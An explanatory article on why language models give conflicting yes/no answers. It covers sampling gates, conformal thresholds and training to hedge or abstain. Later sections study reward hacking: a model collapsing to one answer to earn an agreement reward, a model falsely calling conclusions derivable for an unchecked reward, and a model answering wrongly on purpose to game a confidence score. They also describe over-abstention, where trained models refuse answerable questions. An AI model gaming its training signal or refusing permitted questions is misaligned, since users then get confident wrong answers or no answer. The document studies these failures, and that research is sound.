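A flat "Yes" to the tenant has a decisiveness of about 1 and a confidence of 0.7, so it scores 0.7. "Probably yes" scores close to 1 if readers take it to mean about 70%. A flat "No" scores only 0.3, because only 30% of the samples agree with it. Adding "probably" to the no isn't enough, because readers would still think no was the likelier answer. To be faithful, an assistant that would otherwise have answered no would have to tell the tenant that yes is more likely. If it could do this perfectly, both tenants would hear that the answer leans towards yes by about 70 to 30, and their replies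 would no longer contradict each other.

In 2026, Yona and colleagues presented faithful uncertainty as a form of honesty. In their view, "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. They compare such a model to doctors, whom patients trust because they separate firm diagnoses from hypotheses, not because they know everything.

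They also argue that hedging preserves useful answers. Suppose each answer in a group has a 60% chance of being right. An assistant that must avoid wrong answers has to withhold the whole group, including the 60% that are right, while an assistant that hedges can give them all.

That argument is weaker for yes/no questions. If a model names the television station that first showed an obscure series and has a 60% chance of being right, it has narrowed a long list to one likely answer, but a yes with the same chance of being right is only slightly better than a coin toss. Yona and colleagues also limit their argument to factual questions with clear answers and set aside ambiguous or contested ones, so applying it to the tenant's lease extends it beyond the questions they considered.

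They consider the objection that users prefer confident answers and find constant hedging annoying. They reply that a hedge can apply to just one part of an answer, such as a date or a line of code. In the tenant's case, the assistant could be firm about everything except whether a text message counts as "written" notice. This is more useful than a general warning at the end because it tells the tenant what to look up. A warning on every answer would be even less useful, since users couldn't tell which answers to doubt.

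A more serious problem is that a tenant who hears "I'm confident that the landlord can keep it" will assume that this is probably true, not that the model would probably repeat it. How often a model repeats an answer can differ greatly from how often it is right, as it did for GPT-4.1 on science questions. Yona and colleagues accept that a model can be confident and wrong, and call such errors honest mistakes. But if the assistant's only evidence is how often its samples agree, "I get yes about seven times in ten" is more accurate than "there's a 70% chance that the answer is yes".

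### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have published documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the assistant should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It asks for more explicit warnings when a mistake could have serious consequences. It also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

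1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The ranking has no numbers, so suppose the outcomes score +1, +0.8, 0, −1 and −3, in that order. If the assistant has a 70% chance of being right about the tenant's question, a flat answer has an expected score of −0.2, no answer scores 0, and a hedged answer scores +0.26. With these scores, hedging is best when the chance of being right is between about 56% and 91%. But if the tenant ignores the hedge and acts as if the answer were certain, a hedged mistake does as much harm as a confident one, and the assistant would do better to abstain.

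By default, the *Model Spec* tells the assistant to hedge in ordinary language, such as "I think" or "it might be", and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. This suits most conversations, but it can leave out what the tenant needs. "I think the landlord can keep it" could naturally mean 70% or 95%. With the sums given earlier, the tenant should claim in the first case but not in the second, so it would be worth asking for a number, as long as it is based on something better than the model's own impression.

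A related rule in the document is that the factual content of an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question. Anyone who accepts this rule has little reason to think the content should depend on a random draw.

The context of a conversation can override the advice on uncertainty, which is a guideline, but only explicit instructions can override the rule against lying. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, not a claim that the models already behave this way. It also says that trust will increasingly depend on skills such as communicating uncertainty well. The wording above comes from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises,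 but they mention no change to the advice on uncertainty.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, likewise asks the model to be calibrated and open about its own confidence.

### Does leaving out the split mislead the tenant?

Under the *Model Spec*, an assistant lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Suppose a developer's system draws 20 samples, gets 14 yeses and 6 noes, and shows the tenant only a confident "Yes". By that definition, it's hard to see this as anything but misleading, because the system withheld a split that might have led the tenant to get a second opinion or bring the claim anyway.

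Most assistants generate only one reply, though, so they have no other answers to disclose. Whether the model still "knows" that its answer could have gone the other way depends on what counts as knowing. Yona, Aharoni and Geva point out that a model's confidence, unlike the truth about the world, can be computed from its weights, so the model could in principle learn to report it. But an ordinary reply doesn't necessarily draw on that confidence. When they tested GPT and Gemini models in 2024, a standard prompt produced no hedges, even on questions where samples disagreed. Asking for hedges produced some, but they were only weakly related to how much the samples disagreed. Newer models may do better, but a model that has already written "Yes" and is arguing for it is poorly placed to detect that it might have written "No".

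An assistant that hasn't resampled is therefore more like an adviser who never checked than one who is hiding something. That excuses the single reply more than it excuses the developer, who can learn from tests that the model often gives conflicting answers to the same legal question, even without testing this tenant's question. If the stakes are high, the developer can also pay for more samples. The *Model Spec* similarly says that an assistant that isn't confident enough should gather more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer, especially when a mistake could do real harm.

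### When experts disagree too

Inconsistent answers sometimes reflect unsettled law. If courts disagree about whether a text message is written notice, a model that answers yes on some samples and no on others may be responding to the same considerations that divide the judges. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions were all of this kind.

One could argue that an assistant should pick a side even when its answer might have gone the other way, as courts do. A judge has to decide even the hardest case, and US appeals courts generally assign judges to panels at random, so the result depends partly on luck. But when a panel splits two to one, it publishes the dissent along with the decision, so readers learn that a competent judge disagreed and why. An assistant has no such duty to decide, and if it gives only a yes or no, the user doesn't learn that it might have answered differently or why.

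For such questions, "courts disagree about this" is a better answer than yes or no, and a model could well give it on every sample even while its yes/no verdict flips. It also means something different from "I'm not sure". Yona and colleagues say a model should express doubt differently depending on the cause, because a user can supply a detail they left out, but a gap in the model's knowledge calls for another source. If the law itself is unsettled, the tenant needs both readings of "written" and some idea of which one a local court is likely to adopt.

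Resampling is an unreliable way to find these questions. Claude 3.5 never changed its verdict on nearly 90% of the split-court cases. An assistant that mentioned disagreement only when its own samples differed would have presented most of those disputes as settled.

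## How would a rule that withholds unstable answers work?

A disagreement gate runs the same question through the model several times and gives a plain yes or no only if enough of the answers match. Even a gate that uses only a few samples keeps most contradictory verdicts from reaching users. But with so few samples, whether a user gets an answer depends partly on chance, so the tenant could get a verdict today and a refusal tomorrow. The developer also has to decide what the assistant should say when the answers don't match.

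For the tenant's question, the gate would run like this:

1. Decide whether the question has exactly two possible verdicts and whether a wrong one could do serious harm. If not, answer as usual.
2. Put the identical question to the model K times, each time in a new conversation.
3. Read the verdict in each reply: yes, no or neither.
4. Divide the number of replies that give the most common verdict by K, and compare the result with a threshold such as 80%.
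5. If the share reaches the threshold, give the verdict. If it doesn't, work out why the samples disagree, then state the split, ask the user for a missing fact, look something up, or withhold the verdict.

### What can go wrong at each step

The rule doesn't test answers to questions that the assistant wrongly judges to be harmless. The tenant's message might contain only the clause and a question, and so look the same as a law student's message for a seminar. The judgment about stakes is also a yes/no answer from a model, so it can change on resampling. Developers can reduce this risk by treating doubtful cases as high-stakes, which requires some extra samples.

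The test for whether a question has two possible verdicts can also fail. "Can the landlord keep the deposit?" is phrased as a yes/no question, but the right answer may be that the landlord can keep part of it. And an assistant might give a verdict in reply to an open-ended question, for example by beginning its answer to "What should I do about my deposit?" with "You've lost it."

The samples can make an answer look more stable than it is. A service that stores its replies to identical requests might return the same reply five times, and the gate would record perfect agreement. Sampling at a lower temperature than the assistant normally uses would also overstate the agreement.

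The software has to record who keeps the money according to each reply, because "Yes, you can get it back" and "No, the landlord can't keep it" begin with opposite words but give the same verdict. Some replies fit neither verdict, such as "It depends on how your lease defines writing". If three replies are yes and two are "it depends", discarding those two would turn a 60% majority for yes into a unanimous one. Sethi avoided this by never counting a reply with no readable verdict as agreement. If most replies are "it depends", the assistant should probably give that answer.

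The comparison with the threshold is coarse when K is small. If all five replies give a verdict, they can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so a developer who wants a threshold of 90% has to require unanimity. In one of Sethi's tests, which used three samples per answer, only 2 of 60 arithmetic answers lacked full agreement, so the gate had almost nothing to act on. Sethi recommends that researchers report how often a gate intervenes, because otherwise readers can't tell whether it failed to help or never intervened.

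### A gate with five samples

If s is the stability of a question, five samples are unanimous with probability

s⁵ + (1−s)⁵

where the second term covers the case in which all five give the less common answer. A gate that accepts four matching answers out of five passes more questions, because it adds

5s⁴(1−s) + 5s(1−s)⁴

| Stability | Five of five agree | At least four of five agree |
|---|---|---|
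| 50% | 6% | 38% |
| 60% | 9% | 42% |
| 70% | 17% | 56% |
| 80% | 33% | 74% |
| 90% | 59% | 92% |
| 95% | 77% | 98% |
| 99% | 95% | 99.9% |

Requiring unanimity would withhold an answer to the tenant's question 83% of the time, and to a question with 90% stability 41% of the time. The four-of-five rule would give most of the answers withheld in the second case, but it would also answer more than a third of the questions on which the model is evenly split.

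If the tenant and a neighbour with the same lease and facts each ask once under the four-of-five rule, their chance of getting opposite verdicts drops from 42% to about 3%. However, there is a 49% chance that only one of them gets a verdict. This is still unequal treatment, but it is milder than the opposite verdicts it mostly replaces.

Many unstable questions also pass. If half of the assistant's high-stakes questions had a stability of 95% and the other half 70%, the less stable half would make up 36% of the questions that passed.

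More samples make the gate more predictable. The next table keeps the threshold at 80% and shows how often a question passes.

| Samples | Stability 50% | Stability 70% | Stability 80% | Stability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 56% | 74% | 92% |
| 10 | 11% | 38% | 68% | 93% |
| 20 | 1% | 24% | 63% | 96% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 8% | 58% | 99% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 2% | 56% | 99.9% |

With 50 samples, the chance that only one of the two neighbours gets a verdict falls to 15%. But for a question whose stability is exactly 80%, more samples only lower the chance of passing towards one half. Wherever the developer puts the threshold, whether the questions closest to it get a verdict will depend on luck.

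Adding samples while keeping the unanimity rule makes the rule stricter. A question with a stability of 90% would get 20 matching answers only 12% of the time.

### Stopping early

A gate that requires unanimity can stop sampling at the first disagreement, since the answer has already failed the test. Stopping early doesn't change any of the gate's decisions, and it cuts the average number of samples for the tenant's question from 5 to 3.2. It saves little on very stable questions, which still need nearly five samples on average.

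To save samples on stable questions, the gate has to stop sampling when the answers agree. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which does this for majority voting. After each sample, it calculates how likely the leading answer is to stay ahead if sampling continued forever. If the leading answer has v₁ votes, the next has v₂, and all vote shares were equally likely to begin with, the leader's true share follows a Beta(v₁+1, v₂+1) distribution. Sampling stops once at least 95% of that distribution lies above one half. On a yes/no question, this happens at 4–0, 6–1 or 8–2.

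With a limit of 40 samples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 10 on average, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. On commonsense tasks, which included the yes/no questions in StrategyQA, the average was 15.8 samples.

Adaptive-Consistency identifies the majority answer, though, while a gate must also measure how large the majority is. The tenant's 14 to 6 split satisfies the stopping rule because there is a 96% chance that yes is the more common answer. A gate with a threshold of 80% should require a 95% chance that the majority answer's true share is above 80%, not just above one half. Even if every answer matches, the gate then needs at least 13 answers to pass a question.

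Rules that require a run of matching answers have the same weakness. *BARS* (2026) describes one that stops sampling once a fixed number of consecutive answers agree. If 70% of the answers to a question are yes, five yeses in a row will appear after about 16 or 17 samples on average. A gate that counted such a run as unanimity would therefore nearly always pass the tenant's question eventually.

Checking after every sample also adds errors, because each check is another chance to find a majority that doesn't exist. On an evenly split question, the first four samples all match 12.5% of the time, and the 95% rule would then wrongly find a majority at its first opportunity. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) reports that Wald's test, a classical method for ending an experiment early, works well for choosing when to stop sampling, but that its usual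 error guarantee doesn't hold for that use. *CITE* (2026) offers a rule whose guarantee holds whenever sampling stops, provided the developer names in advance which answer to test.

Guarantees of this kind can require many samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that keeps its error rate below 5% however often it checks, but it can't stop before 53 unanimous samples. The paper's experiments allowed only 20 samples, so this rule would never have ended sampling early. They used a simpler rule that could stop after 9 samples but lacked the guarantee.

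Arithmetic problems can be checked with fewer samples. In *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026), the model solves a problem once in words and once by writing a program, and sampling can stop if the results match. This check doesn't work for a dispute about the word "written", because there is no program to run.

### Estimating the split from one reply

The rule would need the least compute if it used the model's token probabilities to estimate stability instead of drawing extra samples. Those probabilities can replace samples only if the model answers in one word, without reasoning first.

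A developer can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the logits of "True" and "False". Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried this with Qwen3-14B. If z is the "True" logit minus the "False" logit, they estimated the chance that the answer was right as

1 / (1 + e^(−(az+b)))

and fitted a and b on 500 questions with known answers. The system released an answer only if this estimate was above a threshold, which was 65% in one test and 85% in another. Over both tests, it released 20.2% of its answers to trivia questions, and 23.0% of those were wrong under strict grading. This is a poor result for thresholds that high.

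A probe on the model's activations also needs only one reply. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, used a probe to decide which answers to release. Because the threshold stays outside the model, the developer can change how many answers are released without retraining. They also compared token probability, which takes little compute, with semantic entropy, which is based on repeated samples, using three models and three sets of factual questions. Semantic entropy was much better at picking out errors. When each score was used to withhold the same number of answers, 85% of those withheld for high semantic entropy were wrong, compared with 59% of those withheld for low token probability.

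These one-reply scores estimate whether an answer is right, not whether the model would repeat it. They may be most useful for screening. The assistant could score every high-stakes answer once and resample only those with low scores, but it would then miss any unstable answer with a high score.

### Compute and delay

Sethi measured what extra samples cost on 60 school arithmetic problems, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its reasoning mode off. One method drew two samples per problem and went on to four only if the first two disagreed.

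| Method | Replies per problem | Tokens per problem | Cost per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 1 | 257 | $0.15 |
| Four samples | 4 | 1,045 | $0.62 |
| Five samples | 5 | 1,304 | $0.77 |
| Two samples, four if they disagree | 2 | 516 | $0.30 |

At these prices, even 50 samples would cost less than a cent per question. A leading model that reasons at length about a lease would cost far more, but repeated sampling would multiply its cost by a similar factor. The gate also applies only to high-stakes yes/no questions. If these make up 2% of an assistant's traffic and each gets 20 samples, the total number of replies rises by 38%.

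Delay depends on whether the samples run one after another or at the same time. Early stopping saves the most samples when they run in sequence, but the tenant may then wait for a dozen replies. When they run in parallel, the tenant waits for the slowest one. If one reply in ten takes longer than 30 seconds, a batch of five will take longer than that 41% of the time, and a batch of 20 will 88% of the time. The assistant also can't show its verdict word by word, because it doesn't yet know whether the question will pass. A reasonable compromise is to run small batches of perhaps four or five and stop between batches.

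### Setting the threshold on held-out questions

The 80% threshold used so far is an arbitrary round number. Developers can use a set of questions with known answers to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) does this with conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that turn results on past cases into a guarantee about new ones.

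The developer draws samples for each of n questions and scores each answer by how many samples match it. For any threshold, the developer can then count how many questions would have received a wrong answer. An abstention never counts as wrong. The method chooses the lowest threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target error rate. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next question will be an error.

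Suppose a developer has 199 lease questions with known answers, samples 20 answers to each, and sets a target of 5%. The formula then allows at most 9 wrong answers. If 24 wrong answers would have passed at a threshold of 14 matching samples, 11 at 17, and 9 at 18, the developer sets the threshold at 18. The assistant then withholds the tenant's verdict, which has only 14 matching samples. A 5% target requires at least 19 questions, because with fewer, the 1 that the formula adds to the count of wrong answers is enough to exceed the target. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tried this target with 10 or 15 questions, the system abstained on everything.

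One test of the method used Google's Gemini Pro and compared one reply at temperature zero with ten random samples. The questions were puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place, with 3,200 of them used to set the threshold for a target error rate of 5%. The system abstained on 40.5% of new questions and answered 1.5% of them wrongly. When the score was the probability of the whole reply instead, the system had to abstain on 61.4%.

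On trivia questions with a 10% target, the system using the match count abstained on every question when it had 300 or 800 questions for setting the threshold. This suggests that all ten samples supported too many wrong answers, which even the strictest threshold would have let through. How well a gate can be calibrated is limited by how well its score separates right answers from wrong ones.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those on which the assistant abstained. In the puzzle experiment, the system that used reply probabilities gave wrong answers to 3.8% of all questions, which was nearly 10% of those it answered. The tenant who has just received a verdict would care about the second figure. The guarantee is also an average over many questions and many possible calibration sets, so it doesn't mean that the answer about this lease has a 95% chance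 of being right.

Limiting the error rate among answered questions is harder, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate by removing mostly right answers. A 5% target requires at least 19 right answers for each wrong one. One existing method picks the loosest threshold that appears to meet the target on the calibration data. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which this method misses the target on new questions. Their alternative starts from a threshold shown to be safe on a separate set of questions and loosens it by a limited amount.

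Some targets are out of reach without many abstentions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that if a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions, and no more than α of its released answers may be wrong, it must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them. An assistant that is wrong on 30% of lease questions and aims for 10% has to withhold at least 22% of its verdicts. It could get by with that minimum only if every verdict it withheld was wrong.

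All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. They fail if the developer sets it using bar-exam questions and tenants then ask about their own leases, and they can fail when the provider updates the model. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 tests, and 14 missed the 10% error target. The tests were severe, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new questions. None of the 16 missed the target when a monitor withheld answers until it could certify their error rate, but the monitor had to be given the correct answer to every question, including those it withheld. Assistants seldom get that information about real disputes, such as one over a tenant's deposit.

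Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse* that a system can meet an error target by abstaining on almost everything, so they also require a minimum coverage, the share of questions the system answers. They simulated 1,024 situations in which the questions had changed. Their method could guarantee both the error rate and the coverage in 583 of them when it was given the exact change, but in only 8 when it had to estimate the change. In the other cases it gave no guarantee, so the developer at least knows to collect new questions.

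### What the tenant would read

The gate can lead to several different replies, and the right one depends on why the samples disagreed.

| Reply | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Plain verdict | "Yes, this clause lets the landlord keep the deposit." |
| Verdict with the split | "Probably yes, but I'm not consistent on this. I worked through your question 20 times and got yes 14 times and no 6 times. It depends on whether a text message is 'written' notice." |
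| Question | "Does your lease say anywhere what 'written' means, or how you have to send notices? That could change the answer." |
| Verdict after a search | "No. Your state's tenancy law accepts notice by text message, so the landlord can't keep the deposit for this reason." |
| No verdict | "I can't give you a reliable yes or no. The clause doesn't say whether a text message counts as written notice. A tenants' advice service can tell you how local courts treat this, so ask before you give up the claim." |

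Stating the split gives more consistent advice than a strict rule that either answers or refuses. If the tenant asks again tomorrow, the count might be 12 or 16 instead of 14, but the advice will be much the same. Under a strict rule, the same small change near the threshold would turn a confident yes into a refusal.

A search makes sense when the model lacks a published fact, such as the local rule on electronic notice. The assistant then has to add what it found to the question and run the gate again, since the sampled answers may still differ on how the rule applies. If the search shows that courts are divided, the assistant should report that instead of answering yes or no.

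The assistant withholds the verdict as a last resort, when the samples disagree, neither the tenant nor a search can settle the matter, and even a qualified answer would probably do harm. It can still explain which point is in doubt.

### When the disagreement comes from a missing fact

Perhaps the lease has a page of definitions that the tenant didn't paste. The landlord can keep the deposit under this clause if "writing" means paper only, but not if it includes electronic messages. The model has to guess which definition the lease uses, and the 14 to 6 split may only reflect how often it guesses "paper only". More samples would measure that frequency more precisely but wouldn't show what this lease means by "writing". A web search won't find the page either. The tenant can probably find it in a minute, so the assistant should ask.

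To decide what to ask the tenant, the assistant can compare its yes and no replies and list the facts on which their assumptions differ. Before asking about a fact, it can add each possible version to the tenant's question and resample. If "paper only" gives 20 yeses out of 20 and "electronic messages count" gives 19 noes out of 20, that fact explains the split. If the replies still split about 14 to 6 under both versions, the tenant's answer wouldn't settle the matter, and the assistant shouldn't ask about that fact.

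A gate can fail to detect that a question lacks necessary information, because every sampled answer may rest on the same assumption. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) therefore uses one score for whether the question can be answered as asked and another for whether the answer is likely to be right. The system answers only if both scores reach their thresholds. A low answerability score is a reason to ask the user a clarifying question. If only the correctness score is low, that is a reason to search, hedge or withhold the answer.

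Madhusudhan and colleagues tried a more direct check, in which a second call to the model reviewed each answer and either approved it or abstained. On their exam questions with pictures, GPT-5 abstained on 61.7% of unanswerable questions with this check, up from 4.9% without it, but correctly answered only 53.6% of answerable questions, down from 68.3%. Asking the user for the missing fact might recover some of that loss, because a user who has already supplied everything necessary can say so and still get an answer.

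## Can a model be trained to recognise its own unstable answers?

A model can be trained to recognise some of its unstable answers. Training has taught small open models to hedge or withhold many of their doubtful answers to short factual questions. Ideally, the tenant would ask once and hear "probably yes", as if the model had already resampled the question. But most published tests use trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles, and some of the methods would need changes to work on yes/no questions. Training has also left some models refusing everything and others giving the same wrong answer every time.

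### A signal that models can already use

Training a model to recognise its unstable answers can work only if something inside the model distinguishes them from its stable ones. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for such a signal in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. A model's confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as other factors, such as the question's topic.

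The team also steered Gemma's activations to test whether this confidence affects how often it abstains. Gemma abstained less often when steered towards the pattern typical of its confident answers, and more often when steered away from it.

Most of the models answered with a single digit and no reasoning, so a yes/no answer that follows two paragraphs of reasoning about a lease is a harder case. The prompt also strongly encouraged the models to abstain by warning, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, and Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

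Telling a model about the stakes isn't enough to make it act on its confidence. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong.

### Teaching a model to hedge in line with its samples

The most direct method is to train the model on its own answers with suitable hedges added. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) drew ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions. They measured confidence in each answer by the share of the other samples that did not contradict it, then chose a matching hedge from a table based on research into how people interpret hedging words.

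| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | impossible |
| 10–20% | almost impossible |
| 20–30% | unlikely |
| 30–40% | somewhat doubtful |
| 40–55% | possible |
| 55–70% | likely |
| 70–80% | quite likely |
| 80–90% | very likely |
| 90–100% | certain |

They then either had another model work the hedge into the answer or added it at the end, and fine-tuned the original model on the results.

Suppose a developer did this with the tenant's 20 samples. Six of the other 19 samples contradict each yes, so its confidence is 68% and the training text becomes "It is likely that the landlord can keep the deposit." Fourteen of the other 19 contradict each no, so its confidence is 26% and the text becomes "It is unlikely that the landlord has to return the deposit." Both sentences favour the landlord, so a model that learned this perfectly would give every tenant much the same advice.

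Training produced a large improvement, but the results were still well short of perfect. Eikema and colleagues scored how well the confidence expressed in a model's answer matched the consistency of its sampled answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relationship. Three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 before training, and no more than 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty. They scored between 0.71 and 0.79 after training on answers with the hedge worked into the text, and between 0.59 and 0.73 when the hedge was added at the end instead. In tests of the largest model, the gains carried over to two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

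The method doesn't require known correct answers, so the training data is easy to produce. Sampling and rewriting took 15 hours, and fine-tuning took about two and a half on one graphics processor. But if the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, that answer will be labelled "certain" in the training text.

The labels also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that labels made by sampling a model describe only the version that produced the samples. If a later update raised the model's share of yes answers to the tenant's question from 70% to 95%, a model trained on the old samples might still say "likely" when it should say "certain". The developer would have to sample, rewrite and fine-tune again.

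### Rewarding a model for predicting its own agreement

Reinforcement learning can avoid stale labels because it scores answers that the current version of the model has just produced. Most of the experiments here use GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each question, compares each reply's reward with the group's average, and makes the above-average replies more likely.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, used the group to measure agreement too. Their method, FiSCoRe, has the model give ten answers, each labelled "sure" or "unsure", and groups the answers by meaning. The reward for confidence is

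- 1 if at least five of the ten answers share this answer's meaning and the label is "sure"
- 1 if fewer than five do and the label is "unsure"
- 0 otherwise

The total reward also includes points for a correct answer and for following the required format. An "unsure" answer counts as an abstention.

An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions about simple factual relations. They scored each model on whether it still answered questions it had originally got right and abstained on those it had got wrong. Their method, FiSCoRe, beat every alternative they tried on three unfamiliar sets of questions. On new questions of the kind used in training, R-Tuning, an older supervised method, did better, scoring 79.0 against 74.3 for Llama and 82.7 against 76.6 for Qwen. R-Tuning labels each training question as known or unknown, but it made the models abstain too often on other kinds of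 questions. On science exam questions, Llama's share of correct answers fell from 65.3% to 14.6% after R-Tuning, and to 52.4% after FiSCoRe.

The threshold of five would not work on a yes/no question. If all ten samples give a verdict, the more common verdict always appears at least five times, so the model would never be rewarded for labelling it "unsure". A typical group of samples for the tenant's question has seven yeses and three noes. Training would reward the model for labelling each yes "sure" and each no "unsure", so about seven tenants in ten would get a confident yes. A developer would need a stricter threshold, such as eight out of ten.

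### Reporting disagreement or removing it

Training a model to report its disagreement changes the wording of its answers but not the 14 to 6 split, while training it to agree with itself changes the split to 20 to 0. Both would stop the tenant from hearing a flat yes today and a flat no tomorrow, but training for agreement can make the model give the wrong answer every time.

Rewarding a model for recognising its unstable answers can also encourage it to make its answers more stable. Suppose an answer counts as stable if at least eight out of ten samples agree, and the model has learned that it says yes exactly 70% of the time. When it samples a yes, there is a 46% chance that at least seven of the other nine answers will also be yes, so its best label is "unsure", which is correct 54% of the time. When it samples a no, "unsure" is almost always correct. On average, the model can get about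 67% of the available reward. If it changes to always answering yes or always answering no, it can label every answer "sure" and get the full reward, whether or not its answers are correct.

An and Xu added their reward for correct answers partly to stop the model from earning the confidence reward by settling on one wrong answer. Rewarding correct answers requires a reliable answer key, which exists for trivia questions but may not exist for a dispute about whether a text message is written notice.

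Training can make a model consistently wrong even when it still has the information it needs to answer correctly. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model to say whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. They gave it a fixed reward for answering "derivable", even without a proof, to imitate claims that nobody can check. They rewarded "underivable" only if the model also correctly listed everything that does follow.

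Before this training, the model recognised about 99% of the conclusions that do not follow. In one run, the average reward for attempting the "underivable" answer was initially 60% of the guaranteed reward. Within 40 training steps, the model was calling essentially all of those conclusions derivable, and it kept doing so. In ten models that collapsed in this way, a probe fitted to the model's activations before training still separated derivable conclusions from underivable ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. This shows that a steady answer can conflict with information still present in the model, although the reward here was for an unchecked verdict and not for agreement.

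Training on some yes/no questions can also change a model's answers to others. In another experiment, two models judged whether programs were correct or buggy. When training gave a very large reward for a valid attempt to expose a bug, the models found more of the bugs but also called more correct programs buggy. The share of correct programs they judged correct fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. A developer who trained a model on many leases where the right answer is no could similarly push it towards no on leases where the right answer is yes, and its answers might become more stable simply because it had acquired a habit of saying no.

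### Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones

A developer with an answer key can reward correctness directly. Mohamadi and colleagues' version, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scoring rule described earlier as the reward, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above L/(1+L).

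They trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which each inhabitant of an island either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With the penalty L set to 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, but abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones. The trade-off was less favourable on difficult mathematics problems. Raising L from 0 to 10 cut Qwen3.5-4B's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% of all problems, but the model then abstained on 34.4%.

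TruthRL, a related method, uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, which is too low to make abstaining worthwhile on a yes/no question. A developer who wanted the model to abstain when its answer had a 70% chance of being correct would need a penalty above 2.33.

Correctness rewards penalise consistent errors, which is a clear advantage over agreement rewards. But the decision to abstain can vary between samples, just as a verdict can. When the puzzle model trained with L at 1 abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues asked it the same question again. Repeating this raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. This variability is useful on puzzles, but it also means a tenant who gets "I don't know" might ask again and get a flat yes.

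The model can instead answer every question and state its confidence. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, c is the stated confidence and w is the weight on being right, the reward is

wy + 1 − (y − c)²

The squared term is called the Brier score, and this penalty is lowest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. If an answer is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying "70%", 0.25 for "50%" and 0.30 for "100%".

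*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that w should be greater than 1. If w were 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right could improve its score by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward of this type. Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained in a similar way with their own model. It did as well as theirs when mistakes were not penalised, and worse when they were.

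Another option is to let the user set the target accuracy. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to accept this target, t, in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a target of 50% and 9 at 90%. An earlier attempt with the same reward produced a model that abstained about equally often whatever the target.

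He and colleagues trace that failure to the way GRPO divides each reply's score by the standard deviation of its group. In a group of eight replies with six right and two wrong, each wrong reply scores −1.73 after the division whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the model gets no signal that a mistake matters more under the stricter target. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

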